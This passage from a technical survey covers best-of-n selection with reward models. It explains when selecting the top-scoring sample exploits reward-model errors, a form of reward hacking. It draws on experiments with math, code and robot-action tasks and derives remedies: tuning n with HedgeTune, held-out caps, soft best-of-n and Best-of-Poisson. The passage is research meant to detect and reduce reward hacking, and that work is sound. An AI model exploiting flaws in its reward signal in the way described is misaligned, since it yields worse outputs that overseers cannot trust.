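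When the reward models saw only the answer, one curve changed dramatically. On MATH-500, the peak for Tulu-3 8B moved from n = 64 to n = 4, and a clear fall followed. Two further formats tested whether the missing question was to blame:

| Input to Tulu-3 8B | Rank accuracy | Peak n | Loss by n = 256 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 74% | 64 | 0.5 points (−1.2 to 2.2) |
| Answer only | 58% | 4 | 6.0 points (3.2 to 8.8) |
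| Placeholder instead of the question | 70% | 96 | 0.8 points (−0.7 to 2.3) |
| Question from another problem | 61% | 16 | 1.0 points (−1.4 to 3.4) |

The missing question does not seem to be the whole explanation, because the placeholder also hides the question but did not cause a similar fall. The answer-only format also presented the answer as the user's message, whereas the other formats kept the usual exchange between user and assistant. Gui and colleagues therefore regard the change of role as an important possible cause.

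The highest-scoring answers in the failing format were shorter than the rest, contained fewer equations and less often ended with a marked final answer. With the same change of format, selection with a 4-billion-parameter Skywork reward model kept improving up to n = 256. A developer who changes the template around a reward model's input therefore cannot assume that the old peak n still applies.

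### Selecting robot actions

In November 2026, Khattar, Liu and colleagues reported failures of best-of-n in robotics in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*. They tested π0.5, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements, on 60 simulated cases from the LIBERO-Safety benchmark, where a robot arm has to move objects without hitting obstacles or human hands. At each decision, the model proposed up to 75 short action sequences. A second simulator, called the verifier, predicted the outcome of each sequence and scored it for safety and progress, weighted equally. The robot executed the top-scoring sequence for five control steps and then chose again.

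Khattar and colleagues put three kinds of error into the verifier. One added random errors with a standard deviation of 10 cm to the predicted object positions. The other two made the simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly to commands. Averaged over the 60 cases and three errors, selection still helped a little. Safe completion, meaning the robot finished the task without violating a constraint, rose from 43.8% at n = 1 to 47.0% at n = 75. With a perfect verifier, it reached 49.8%. Violations fell from 10.3% to 9.1% with the flawed verifiers, and to 4.5% with the perfect one.

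In some tasks the gains disappeared at large n:

| Tasks and verifier error | n | Safe completion | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human safety, level 2; arm too responsive | 30 → 75 | 82% → 70% | 10% → 18% |
| Obstacle avoidance, level 0; arm too responsive | 30 → 50 | 34% → 14% | 4% → 16% |
| Handing over a soda can; position noise | 5 → 75 | 50% → 10% | 0% → 0% |
| Placing a banana; arm not responsive enough | 5 → 50 | 60% → 20% | 40% → 80% |

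Khattar and colleagues chose these examples after seeing the results, and each percentage comes from only 10 episodes for the single tasks and 50 for the groups. With more repetitions, the human-safety result persisted, with a drop from 77% to 64%, but the obstacle result weakened. In both of those groups the average proxy reward also fell between n = 30 and n = 75, so neither is a clear case of the proxy improving while the outcome gets worse. A task with a frying pan is a clearer example. Between n = 5 and n = 75, its proxy reward rose from 0.119 to 0.196, while the score of the same actions in an accurate simulator fell from 0.004 to −0.001. Safe completion in that task stayed near zero, though it reached 100% with a perfect verifier.

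An episode can contain 40 successive selections, each affecting which choices the robot faces next. The formula for V(n) describes a single selection, so it does not predict the shape of a curve for whole episodes. Single decisions, however, follow the familiar pattern. With position noise, Khattar and colleagues picked the action with the best progress score among those the verifier predicted to be safe. The number of selected actions that were actually unsafe rose from 95 at n = 5 to 161 at n = 75. A filter that relies on the verifier's safety predictions cannot remove these errors.

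Khattar and colleagues then tried soft best-of-n, which picks a candidate at random with probability proportional to exp(λ × score), after putting the scores on a common scale. They kept n at 75 and tested four values of λ. The table shows the settings they highlight:

| Verifier error | λ | Safe completion, hard → soft | Violations, hard → soft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm not responsive enough | 16 | 48.7% → 53.0% | 7.8% → 5.2% |
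| Arm too responsive | 8 | 47.8% → 52.2% | 9.5% → 7.2% |
| Position noise | 2 | 44.5% → 45.8% | 9.8% → 8.2% |

These gains are modest. With 600 episodes per setting, a difference in safe completion has a standard error of nearly 3 points if the episodes are independent, and Khattar and colleagues chose these values of λ using the same cases. The first two results exceed the 49.8% that hard selection achieved with a perfect verifier. That may be luck, or it may mean that a score that covers only the next five steps imperfectly predicts whether the task will be finished.

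A second remedy was to refit the weights of the safety and progress scores. This worked well on the human-safety tasks with an over-responsive arm, where safe completion now rose from 80% at n = 30 to 86% at n = 75. A broader test compared it with soft selection using the original weights. Safe completion was slightly higher after refitting with the over-responsive arm (53.9% versus 52.3%) but lower with the under-responsive arm (48.8% versus 54.2%). With position noise, the fitting procedure set the safety weight to zero, and both safe completion and violations increased.

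### Age and size of the tested models

According to *From Curiosity to Caution*, work from 2023 observed that true reward commonly rises and then falls as n grows. The newer measurements suggest that average accuracy on checkable tasks rarely does this at the sample counts tested. A large n may do harm on individual prompts much more often than it lowers the average, but nobody has reliably measured how often.

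True reward is more likely to fall when the reward model is small or was trained on little data. Gao and colleagues provide the best evidence for this, because they varied size and data separately. But large reward models can also do harm, as Nemotron-4, with 340 billion parameters, did on MBPP+. A reward model's accuracy on the task seems to be a better guide to the risk than its size, since all six reward models with a top-score defect ranked MBPP+ answers little better than chance, or worse.

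Most of these experiments use small open models that are well behind the best systems of late 2026. Models such as Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4o mini generated the answers, and the Skywork-V2 reward models date from 2025. Aouad and colleagues trained new proxies in 2026, but only for the experiment and with at most 4 billion parameters. It is still unknown how the reward models in today's leading systems behave at large n.

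Results with older reference models may not carry over, even with the same reward model. On MBPP+, the four programs that Eurus-RM-7B scored highest were 13 points more accurate than average when Llama 3 8B wrote them, and 13 points less accurate when Claude 3 Haiku did. Between the peak and n = 32, accuracy fell by 1 point with Llama and 18 points with Claude.

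## Choosing n from samples with known true reward

The most direct remedy for a falling V(n) is to measure the curve and set n at its peak. To do this, a developer collects answers from the reference model, scores them with the reward model, and labels them with their true reward. The labels can come from people or from unit tests. Khalaf and colleagues also suggest using a language model as a judge, or a stronger reward model that would be too expensive to run on every query. The measured peak is then the peak of the judge's scores, and if the judge overrates the same answers as the reward model, the measured curve can keep rising while real quality falls.

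### Estimating the curve from labelled answers

Suppose a prompt has K labelled answers, and let r_j be the true reward of the answer with the j-th lowest proxy score. Gui and colleagues estimate V(n) by

V̂(n) = Σ_{j=n}^{K} [C(j−1, n−1) / C(K, n)] · r_j

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the probability that answer j has the highest score when best-of-n draws n of the K answers at random, since the other n − 1 must then come from the j − 1 answers that score lower. Averaged over prompts, V̂(n) is an unbiased estimate of V(n).

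### HedgeTune

HedgeTune, an algorithm by Khalaf and colleagues, searches for the n at which the slope of V is zero. It takes a set of answers with both proxy and true rewards as input and doesn't need the language model's probabilities.

The first step is to replace each proxy score with its quantile u. If there are several prompts, the quantiles must be computed separately for each prompt, because best-of-n only compares answers to the same prompt.

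The second step estimates the slope of V. The formula for V′(n) in the discussion of the single-extremum theorem contains the factor

ψ(u, n) = 1/n + ln u

Statisticians call ψ the score function, a name unrelated to the reward model's scores. HedgeTune replaces the integral in that formula by a sum over the M labelled answers:

R(n) = Σᵢ r(uᵢ) · ψ(uᵢ, n) · n·uᵢ^(n−1) · (1/M)

The third step finds the n where this residual is zero, by bisection or Newton's method, and rounds it to the nearest integer. In terms of the calibration curve, the condition is

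∫₀¹ Q(u)·(1 + n ln u)·u^(n−1) du = 0

In the five-percent example, Q(u) is u up to 0.95 and zero afterwards, so the integral becomes

∫₀^0.95 uⁿ(1 + n ln u) du = [0.95^(n+1) / (n+1)] · [1/(n+1) + n ln 0.95]

The first bracket is never zero. Setting the second to zero gives n(n+1) = −1/ln 0.95 = 19.5, so n = 3.94. Rounding gives n = 4, which matches the peak found earlier.

Khalaf and colleagues tested HedgeTune on another curve with a known answer, Q(u) proportional to u¹²(1−u). There V(n) is proportional to n/((n+12)(n+13)), which peaks at n = √156, or about 12.5, and HedgeTune found this value. The whole numbers n = 12 and n = 13 are equally good.

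A zero slope identifies the best n only if V has a single peak. A developer can avoid this assumption by computing V̂(n) for every n in the pool and choosing the n with the highest value. This requires no extra labels and almost no computation, so the root-finding step offers little advantage when n is the only setting to tune. Khalaf and colleagues also use HedgeTune to set the inverse temperature of soft selection and the mean of a Poisson-distributed sample count.

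### The HedgeTune experiments

In the first experiment, a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters wrote 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post. The true reward was the score from a reward model trained on summarization preferences. To create a proxy with a known defect, Khalaf and colleagues kept these scores for most summaries but reversed their order among the best 5%, 10%, 15% or 20%. They measured how often the selected summary beat a random one by at least 10% in true reward, for n up to 1,000. This frequency rose and then fell as n increased, and HedgeTune located the peaks.

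The planted defect is milder than the one in the five-percent example. The summary at the threshold where the reversal begins gets the highest proxy score. Even with unlimited samples, best-of-n would therefore return a summary better than at least 80% of the others.

The second experiment used reward models whose errors arose in training rather than being built in. Its data came from a public collection of 1,000 prompts, each with 12,600 answers from a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences, supplied the true reward. Khalaf and colleagues trained proxies with 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 of AlpacaRM's pairwise preferences. In half of the training sets, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human annotators. Four training sets of each kind and four random seeds gave 32 proxies, which scored the answers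 to 800 prompts.

True reward fell more with noisy labels and with less training data. Where V peaked at an intermediate n, stopping there avoided the fall. With some proxies, true reward fell from the second sample onwards, so the best choice was n = 1. With some proxies trained on 20,000 or 80,000 noisy comparisons, true reward fell or stayed flat over small and medium n and then rose suddenly. When a curve falls and then rises, its slope is zero only at the worst n, so an algorithm that simply returns the root of the slope would choose that n.

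Khalaf and colleagues do not describe choosing n on one set of prompts and testing it on another in either experiment. The results show that the peak exists and can be found with the equation, but they give little evidence of how well a tuned n carries over to new prompts. Khalaf and colleagues also note that an ordinary hyperparameter search would find a good setting in the second experiment. In their conference slides, they describe HedgeTune as a one-time calibration that needs only a small set of labelled answers. They add that tuning also helped on the question sets MMLU-Pro and GPQA, with reward models of up to 8 billion parameters.

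### The peak of a fitted curve

A developer who knows the true reward at only a few values of n can fit a formula to them and calculate its peak. The formula of Gao and colleagues, d(α − βd), peaks at d = α/(2β), where d is the square root of the KL divergence. The standard KL formula converts this distance into a sample count:

log n − (n−1)/n = α²/(4β²)

For large n the left side is close to log n − 1, so n is roughly exp(1 + α²/(4β²)). The exponential makes n very sensitive to errors in the fitted constants:

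| Peak distance d | n at the peak | n if d is 10% too low | n if d is 10% too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5 | 8 |
| 1.5 | 25 | 16 | 40 |
| 2 | 147 | 68 | 343 |
| 3 | 22,000 | 4,000 | 146,000 |

If the formula is right, such errors reduce true reward only slightly, because the curve is flat near its top. Missing d by 10% in either direction loses only 1% of the peak gain. Overshooting then mainly wastes computation on unnecessary samples.

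The formula can be badly wrong for a reward model with a sharp defect. When fitted to the exact gains at n = 2 and n = 4 in the five-percent example, it puts the peak at n = 6. That error is tolerable, since true reward is 0.60 there and 0.62 at the actual peak. But at n = 50, the fitted curve predicts a gain of 0.08 over a random answer, while best-of-n actually does 0.38 worse than a random answer. A developer can use the fit to decide where to look for the peak, but should still measure true reward at that n.

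### Testing a cap on held-out prompts

When n is chosen because it has the highest estimated V, that estimate tends to be too high, for the same reason that the winning answer's score does. Gui and colleagues therefore chose n on one half of the prompts and measured the result on the other half, then swapped the halves. They did this for the 65 combinations of reward model and task in PPE, where the default was n = 32.

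The rule first computes the top-score excess, which is the accuracy of the four top-scoring answers minus the average accuracy of all 32. If the excess is negative, the rule caps n at whichever of eight values between 1 and 32 has the highest estimated accuracy. Otherwise, n stays at 32.

Averaged over all 65 combinations, the cap raised accuracy by 0.85 percentage points (95% interval 0.19 to 1.68). Almost all of the gain came from the six combinations with a top-score defect, where accuracy rose by an average of 9.2 points (5.2 to 13.8). In five of the six, the cap recovered all the accuracy lost between the best n and n = 32. In the sixth, which used the Skywork model, it recovered 3.9 of the 4.3 points lost. Four of the six gains remain statistically significant after correcting for the number of combinations tested.

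For the four reward models whose best n was 1, however, choosing n this way means not using the reward model on that task.

Gui and colleagues then asked whether simpler statistics could have predicted where a cap would help. Of the 130 tests (two per combination), nine had a held-out gain with a 95% interval above zero, eight on MBPP+ and one on GPQA. The table compares three predictors. The AUC is the probability that a predictor assigns more risk to one of these nine tests than to one of the others. A predictor with no information would have an AUC of 0.5 and an average precision of about 0.07.

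| Predictor | AUC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Low top-score excess | 0.983 | 0.825 |
| Low rank accuracy | 0.972 | 0.747 |
| Spread of the highest scores | 0.355 | 0.057 |

The difference between the first two could be due to chance. An ordinary accuracy test on the task at hand would have given nearly the same warning in these data. The third predictor, which uses no labels, did worse than chance, so unlabelled scores seem a poor basis for deciding when to cap n.

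The top-score excess can also miss a serious defect if it covers too wide a range of scores. In the five-percent example, the top eighth of the scores includes many good answers from just below the 95th percentile. Its average true reward is 0.55, compared with 0.45 overall, so the rule would leave n at 32, where true reward is only 0.18. With the top two of 32 answers instead of the top four, the excess would be strongly negative and the rule would lower n. Gui and colleagues tried both widths on PPE and found similar predictive accuracy, but the right width depends on where the defect begins. Choosing the n with the highest V̂(n) in every case would avoid this problem, but might cap n because of noise.

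### The number of labels

V̂(n) becomes noisier as n grows, because it depends on fewer of the labelled answers. It is therefore least precise at large n, where a defect matters most. With K answers per prompt, the estimate is roughly as precise as an average over 2K/n − 1 labels. For K = 256, this is 31 labels per prompt at n = 16, 7 at n = 64, and 1 at n = 256.

The peak can be hard to locate even in a large pool. Gui and colleagues had 128,000 labels for their MATH-500 experiment with different input formats. When the Tulu-3 reward model was given both the question and the answer, the exact estimate of the peak was n = 68, but eight ways of smoothing the calibration curve gave values from 6 to 45. This uncertainty matters little because the accuracy curve was nearly flat. In the answer-only format, where accuracy clearly fell, the exact estimate was n = 3 and all eight smoothed estimates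 were 3 or 4.

When people, rather than a program, have to judge the answers, the developer can avoid most of the work by labelling only the answers that best-of-n would return. The developer draws the answers in random order, scores each one, and labels an answer only if it has the highest score so far. The latest labelled answer is always the one that best-of-n would return from the answers drawn so far, so these labels give the true reward for every n up to the total drawn. The expected number of labels per prompt is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which is 4.7 for n = 64 and 7.5 for n = 1,000. For 500 prompts with 64 answers each, this reduces the total from 32,000 labels to about 2,400. Each prompt then contributes a single run instead of an average over many subsets, which makes its curve noisier, but the developer can use the time saved to label answers to more prompts.

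### Prompts with different peaks

A single n is a compromise if true reward peaks at different values of n for different prompts. Suppose the reward model ranks the answers perfectly on half of the prompts and behaves as in the five-percent example on the other half. The average true reward then peaks at 0.73, when n = 6. Using n = 4 on the flawed prompts and n = 64 on the others would raise the average to 0.80. Yano and colleagues' results suggest that prompts do differ this way, since average accuracy kept rising up to n = 8,192 while accuracy on some prompts collapsed.

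The best n can also depend on which model writes the answers. On MBPP+, Eurus-RM-7B's top-score excess changed sign between answer-generating models, and Gui and colleagues report the same for the other five defective combinations. A cap on n chosen using a mixture of models may suit none of them. A developer who replaces the reference model should therefore measure the curve again.

Choosing n separately for each prompt is harder because the choice has to rely on what is known without labels, such as the type of task or the scores. Labelling answers to the prompt itself would make best-of-n unnecessary, since one could return the answer with the best label. A practical compromise is to sort prompts into a few groups and tune n within each. Using more groups can make n suit each prompt better, but leaves fewer labels per group.

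Adaptive stopping rules decide during sampling whether to draw another answer. A rule that stops when the best score no longer improves much saves computation, but it is not designed to detect a fall in true reward. In the five-percent example, the proxy reward rises most clearly just when selection starts to pick the worthless answers.

*Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) uses a minimum score that depends on the number of samples. It generates 150 answers for each of 500 prompts based on film reviews, then uses a statistical test to identify hard prompts, where fewer than about 5% of answers are good. The scores on these prompts determine the minimum, which rises from 0.26 for 4 samples to 0.75 for 32. A larger n needs a higher minimum because the best of many bad answers tends to score higher than the best of a few. This guards against accepting a bad answer that scores well by chance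 on a hard prompt. It cannot correct errors in the highest scores, because answers with those scores pass any minimum.

Stopping at a threshold can still reduce the damage, since it ends the search before the scores become extreme. In the five-percent example, returning the first answer that scores above the 69th percentile gives an expected true reward of 0.69 after an average of 3.2 draws, compared with 0.62 for best-of-4. But the threshold has to be right, because a rule with its threshold at the 95th percentile returns only worthless answers.

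### Selecting by the estimated calibration curve

Tuning n uses the labels only to choose one number, although they also show which scores are unreliable. With enough labels to estimate Q, a developer could instead draw n answers and return the one with the highest estimated Q(u). If the estimate is correct, the expected true reward is the average of the largest Q(u) among the n answers. Drawing another answer cannot lower this maximum, so the expected true reward never falls as n increases.

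In the five-percent example, the rule avoids the top 5% of scores and picks the highest-scoring answer below them. Its expected true reward is

0.95 − (1 − 0.05^(n+1))/(n+1)

| n | Best-of-n | Highest Q(u) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| 50 | 0.07 | 0.93 |

Even the best tuned n reaches only 0.62, so capping n discards most of the information the reward model provides about the other 95% of the answers.

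These figures assume that the developer knows each candidate's quantile among all the answers the reference model might write to the prompt. The n candidates alone give only a rough estimate of it. If the developer has only those candidates, a simple substitute is to return the answer at a fixed rank. With 50 candidates, returning the answer with the seventh-highest score gives 0.85 in the example, which is less than 0.93 but far above the 0.07 of best-of-50.

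Errors in the estimated curve limit the benefit. If the estimate is never off by more than ε, the selected answer's Q(u) is within 2ε of the best available, for any n. Keeping ε small is difficult at the top quantiles, where labels are scarce. Choosing the maximum of a noisy estimate also favors quantiles where the noise is positive, which is the winner's curse again. One precaution is to avoid quantiles with too few labels. This usually sacrifices little true reward, because a good reward model's answers at the 99th percentile are almost as good as those above it.

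If Q is an average over prompts, the guarantee covers only the average, so true reward can still fall on individual prompts. The rule also can't separate good answers from bad ones at the same quantile. If the top 5% contains a few excellent answers among many worthless ones, the rule discards them all.

Recalibrating the score itself could help with this last problem, because it can change the order of the answers. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) takes this approach to reduce reward hacking. It combines several language models and reward models in a weighted product of their judgments, known as a logarithmic opinion pool, and tunes the weights on a small set of samples with known true reward. A reward model that is unreliable on those samples gets less weight. In tests on mathematics and questions about images, this calibration reduced reward hacking while preserving performance. The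 benefit depends on how strongly the models' errors correlate, since models that overrate the same answers cannot correct each other. Khattar and colleagues' robot experiments used a simpler form of this idea, refitting the safety and progress weights, with mixed results.

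## Soft best-of-n and Poisson-distributed sample counts

Lowering n makes selection less aggressive. Soft best-of-n can have a similar effect even with many candidates, because it sometimes returns one that does not have the highest score. Best-of-Poisson always returns the highest-scoring candidate but draws a random number of candidates each time. Both methods approximate the tilted distribution, which is infeasible to sample from directly.

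### How soft best-of-n selects

Soft best-of-n draws n answers from the reference model, scores them, and returns answer i with probability

p_i = exp(λ·s_i) / Σ_j exp(λ·s_j)

where s_i is the proxy reward of answer i and the sum runs over the n candidates. Suppose three candidates score 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. With λ = 5, the method returns them with probabilities 8%, 35% and 57%. With λ = 20, the top candidate gets 88% and the lowest almost nothing.

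Familiar methods appear at the extremes of the two settings:

| Setting | Distribution of the returned answer |
|---|---|
| n = 1, or λ = 0 | the reference model |
| λ → ∞ with n fixed | best-of-n |
| n → ∞ with λ fixed | the tilted distribution with inverse temperature λ |

*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) describes an equivalent way to run the method, which adds independent noise to each score and returns the answer with the highest noisy score. If the noise is a standard Gumbel variable divided by λ, the selection probabilities are exactly those above. The standard deviation of this noise is about 1.28/λ, so score differences much smaller than that have little influence on the choice.

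For a fixed λ, drawing more candidates can't push the selection arbitrarily far from the reference model. When scores lie between 0 and 1, Aminian and colleagues bound the KL divergence by

log( n / (1 + (n−1)·e^(−λ)) )

which stays below λ for every n. For best-of-n, by contrast, the divergence usually grows like log n. This makes soft selection much safer at large n. In the five-percent example, with the score quantile as the proxy reward, soft selection among 50 candidates with λ = 4.6 has an expected true reward of about 0.59, compared with 0.07 for best-of-50.

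However, soft selection never makes a lower-scoring candidate more likely to be chosen than a higher-scoring one. If the best answers score just below a band of worthless ones, each worthless candidate is still more likely to be chosen than any good one. With λ = 4.6 and a large n, the method returns an answer from the worthless top 5% about 21% of the time. The previous section's rule of returning the seventh-highest of 50 candidates reaches 0.85 because it can skip the top scores.

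Unlike best-of-n, soft best-of-n also depends on the scale of the scores. Adding a constant to every score changes nothing, but doubling every score has the same effect as doubling λ. A single outlier can make soft best-of-n behave almost like best-of-n. For example, if the scores are 1, 2, 3 and 12, the last candidate is selected with probability above 99.9% even at λ = 1. Replacing scores with their quantiles, as Khalaf and colleagues do in their analysis, prevents this, but selection then ignores how far apart the scores are.

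### Convergence to the tilted distribution

*Multiple Importance Sampling for Guided Speculative Inference* (2026) describes soft best-of-n as importance resampling, which uses draws from one distribution to sample from another. The tilted distribution's normalizing constant is the average of exp(λ × score) over everything the reference model might write. Soft best-of-n estimates this constant with the average over n candidates, which becomes more accurate as n grows.

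Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, bound the remaining difference. Let π_λ be the tilted distribution and π_(n,λ) the distribution of the answer that soft best-of-n returns. Then

KL(π_λ ‖ π_(n,λ)) ≤ log(1 + CV²/n)

where CV is the standard deviation of exp(λ × score) divided by its mean, both taken over the reference model's answers. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n. If all scores lie between 0 and 1, it is at most

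sinh²(λ/2) / n

whatever the distribution of scores. To guarantee a divergence of at most ε, it is enough that λ ≤ log(1 + 4nε). In this worst case n has to grow exponentially with λ. The worst case is a reward model that gives a high score to very few answers, because the candidates must include such an answer before the method can select it.

The bound is much smaller for quantile scores, because their CV² equals (λ/2)·coth(λ/2) − 1, which grows only about half as fast as λ. With λ = 5 and n = 64, the bound is 0.02 nats for quantile scores and 0.57 nats in the worst case.

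Verdun and colleagues also state that the 1/n rate cannot be improved in general. Specifically, their second theorem puts the total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any set of answers, at no less than a constant divided by √(n−1). A small example contradicts this. Suppose a model gives one of two answers with equal probability, with scores 0 and 1, and set λ = log 3 so that the better answer has three times the weight. The tilted distribution then returns the better answer with probability 0.75. Soft best-of-n approaches this value as follows:

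| n | Probability of the better answer | Actual KL divergence | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.625 | 0.0354 | 0.118 |
| 4 | 0.694 | 0.0077 | 0.061 |
| 8 | 0.724 | 0.0017 | 0.031 |

Each doubling of n roughly halves the upper bound but divides the actual divergence by more than four. This happens because the estimated normalizing constant is too high for some candidate sets and too low for others, so its errors, which are of order 1/√n, mostly cancel when averaged over candidate sets. The probabilities are then off by order 1/n, and since the KL divergence is roughly quadratic in small differences, it falls like 1/n². Verdun and colleagues support their claim with a two-answer case in which they give the exact divergence as CV²/n. That cannot be right, because it exceeds their upper bound of log(1 + CV²/n). The error does no practical harm, since soft best-of-n converges faster than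 they claim.

Their third theorem bounds the loss in proxy reward. When scores lie between 0 and 1, the average score under soft best-of-n with n candidates is lower than the tilted distribution's by at most a fraction M/(M+n), where M = exp(λ) / (average of exp(λ × score)) − 1. For quantile scores and λ = 4.6, M is about 3.6, so the shortfall is at most about 10% with 32 candidates and 3.5% with 100.

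High scores are rarer among long answers. Verdun and colleagues illustrate this with sequences of independent parts whose scores are averaged. Tilting each part separately can give exactly the same distribution as tilting whole sequences, but sampling gives different results in the two cases. Suppose an answer has ten parts, each good half the time. In the best of four whole answers, 66% of the parts are good on average. Choosing the best of four versions of each part raises this to 94% for the same amount of generated text. Such stepwise selection needs a score for unfinished answers. *Multiple Importance Sampling for Guided Speculative Inference* applies a soft version of it to successive steps of reasoning. Stepwise selection is also much stronger, so errors in the stepwise score have many chances to affect the result.

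### Regret bounds for soft and hard selection

Convergence to the tilted distribution says nothing about true reward, because that distribution uses the same flawed scores. Aminian and colleagues bound the regret in true reward. Their comparator policy always returns an answer with the highest possible true reward. Two coverage coefficients enter the bound. C_true is 1 divided by the probability that the reference model writes such an answer, and C_proxy is 1 divided by the probability that it writes an answer with the highest possible score. Both rewards lie between 0 and R. The regret of soft best-of-n is then at most

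√ε_λ·(√C_proxy + √C_true) + R·√(2·log(1 + (C_proxy − 1)/n)) + log(C_true)/λ

The first term reflects errors in the reward model, the second the limited number of candidates, and the third the softness of the selection. The error measure is

ε_λ = (1/λ)·log E[exp(λ × squared error)]

where the expectation is over the reference model's answers. At small λ this is close to the mean squared error. As λ grows, the largest errors count more and more, and in the limit only the largest squared error matters.

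The bound for best-of-n follows by letting λ go to infinity. The third term disappears, but the first then depends on the worst error on any answer, however rare. With unlimited candidates, the soft bound is lower whenever

log(C_true)/λ < (√ε_∞ − √ε_λ)·(√C_proxy + √C_true)

that is, when the cost of softness is less than the reduction in the error term. (Aminian and colleagues leave out the square roots on ε in their version of this condition.) If the reward model makes no errors, the hard bound is lower.

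A method with a smaller regret bound can still have higher regret. Suppose that 1% of the reference model's answers are correct, with true reward 1, and the rest are wrong, with true reward 0. The reward model scores every answer perfectly except for one in a million, where it scores a correct answer as wrong or a wrong answer as correct. Both coverage coefficients are about 100. With unlimited candidates, the best soft bound is 0.91, at λ = 6.8, while the bound for best-of-n is 20, which is uninformative because the reward cannot exceed 1. Yet best-of-n returns a wrong answer at most once in 10,000 selections, so its regret is at most 0.0001. Soft selection with λ = 6.8 returns a wrong answer about 10% of the time.

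The bounds also can't be used to choose n. For any λ, more candidates reduce the second term and leave the others unchanged, so the bound keeps falling even after true reward has peaked. Coverage is also a problem, because C_proxy and the bound are both extremely large if only one particular long text gets the highest score.

### The best inverse temperature

To tune λ, a developer needs to know how the expected true reward changes as selection becomes sharper. For a fixed set of candidates, raising λ shifts probability from those that score below the set's average to those above it:

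dp_i/dλ = p_i·(s_i − s̄), where s̄ = Σ_j p_j·s_j

Multiplying by the true rewards r_i and adding up gives Σ p_i·r_i·(s_i − s̄). This is the covariance of true reward and score within the candidate set, with each candidate weighted by its probability of selection. Averaging over candidate sets gives the slope of expected true reward, so at the best finite, positive λ

E[ Cov(true reward, score | candidate set) ] = 0

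Khalaf and colleagues derive this condition in their appendix. In the main text, however, they print a different one, in which the covariance of true reward and score under the overall distribution of selected answers is zero. By the law of total covariance,

overall covariance = average covariance within sets + covariance of the sets' averages

Some candidate sets contain better answers than others, and the better sets may have both higher scores and higher true rewards. This contributes to the last term, but λ cannot change which candidates were drawn. For example, when n = 1, λ has no effect and the covariance within each set is zero, but the overall covariance in the five-percent example is still 0.06.

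Using the wrong condition can also lead to changing λ in the wrong direction. With three candidates in the five-percent example, the overall covariance is still positive (0.006) in the limit of hard selection, which suggests that λ should be as large as possible. But soft selection with λ = 20 does slightly better than hard selection, 0.612 versus 0.611. The two conditions agree only as n goes to infinity, because the average then stops varying between sets.

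HedgeTune, the procedure from the previous section, can search for the zero of the correct condition by simulating many candidate sets. Khalaf and colleagues warn that their single-extremum theorem doesn't cover soft best-of-n and that the search can be numerically unstable. As with n, trying a range of λ values is simpler, because the expected true reward for each set of labelled candidates is Σ p_i·r_i at any λ.

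### Best-of-Poisson

Soft best-of-n has two settings, n and λ. Khalaf and colleagues proposed Best-of-Poisson to reach nearly the same distributions with a single setting, μ. It draws a number n′ from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, generates n′ + 1 answers, and returns the one with the highest score. The extra answer ensures there is at least one. On average, the method generates μ + 1 answers. With μ = 3.5, for example, it generates a single answer 3% of the time and nine or more about as often.

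The distribution of the selected answer's score quantile follows from the argument used for best-of-n. The selected quantile is at most u if all n′ + 1 quantiles are. The extra answer satisfies this with probability u and the others with probability u^n′, which has to be averaged over n′:

E[u^n′] = Σ_k e^(−μ)·(μ^k/k!)·u^k = e^(−μ)·e^(μu) = e^(−μ(1−u))

The distribution function is therefore

F(u) = u·e^(−μ(1−u))

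and its derivative is the density

f(u) = (1 + μu)·e^(−μ(1−u))

At μ = 0 this density is flat, as it is for the reference model. As μ grows, it concentrates near u = 1. The mean of a variable between 0 and 1 is 1 minus the integral of its distribution function, so

mean quantile = 1 − ∫₀¹ F(u) du = 1 − 1/μ + (1 − e^(−μ))/μ²

To find the KL divergence from the reference model, average log f(u) over the selected answers. Substituting t = 1 + μu and integrating by parts gives

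KL = log(1+μ) − 1 + (e^(−(μ+1))/μ)·∫₁^(μ+1) (e^t/t) dt

The last integral has no elementary formula, but standard software can compute it as a difference between two values of the exponential integral function.

### How close the distributions are

Khalaf and colleagues compared this divergence with that of the tilted distribution that has the same mean quantile. Their numerical evaluation put the excess at no more than 0.007 nats for any μ. Even this overstates it: the formula gives a maximum of only about 0.0007, near μ = 3.3. The gap for best-of-n is larger, though still small:

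| Rule | Mean quantile | KL divergence | Smallest possible KL for that mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-2 | 0.667 | 0.193 | 0.173 |
| Best-of-3 | 0.750 | 0.432 | 0.409 |
| Best-of-Poisson, μ = 3.5 | 0.793 | 0.5867 | 0.5861 |

A small change to Best-of-Poisson removes the gap altogether. Draw n from a Poisson distribution with mean λ and, if it comes out as zero, draw it again. The selected quantile then has the distribution function

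Σ_(n≥1) (λⁿuⁿ/n!) / (e^λ − 1) = (e^(λu) − 1) / (e^λ − 1)

and its density is proportional to e^(λu), which is the tilted distribution exactly. The average number of answers is λ/(1 − e^(−λ)), or about 4.65 for λ = 4.6. Soft best-of-n would need an unlimited number of candidates to match the same distribution exactly.

These results hold when the proxy reward is the score quantile. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* notes that Best-of-Poisson's close approximation assumes uniformly distributed scores. Both Best-of-Poisson and best-of-n use only the order of the scores, so neither can adjust when one raw score is far above the rest.

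In an example from Verdun and colleagues, a model has three possible outputs, with probabilities 75%, 20% and 5% and scores 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-5 has an average score of 0.277 at a divergence of 0.60 nats. Best-of-Poisson reaches the same average at about 0.55 nats, but the tilted distribution needs only 0.31. Much of the divergence in best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson comes from favoring the middle output over the worst one, although their scores differ little. Soft best-of-n with raw scores can come close to the tilted distribution here if n is large enough, but using raw scores makes it vulnerable to scores that are high only because of reward model error.

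### Why a random sample count cannot beat the best fixed n

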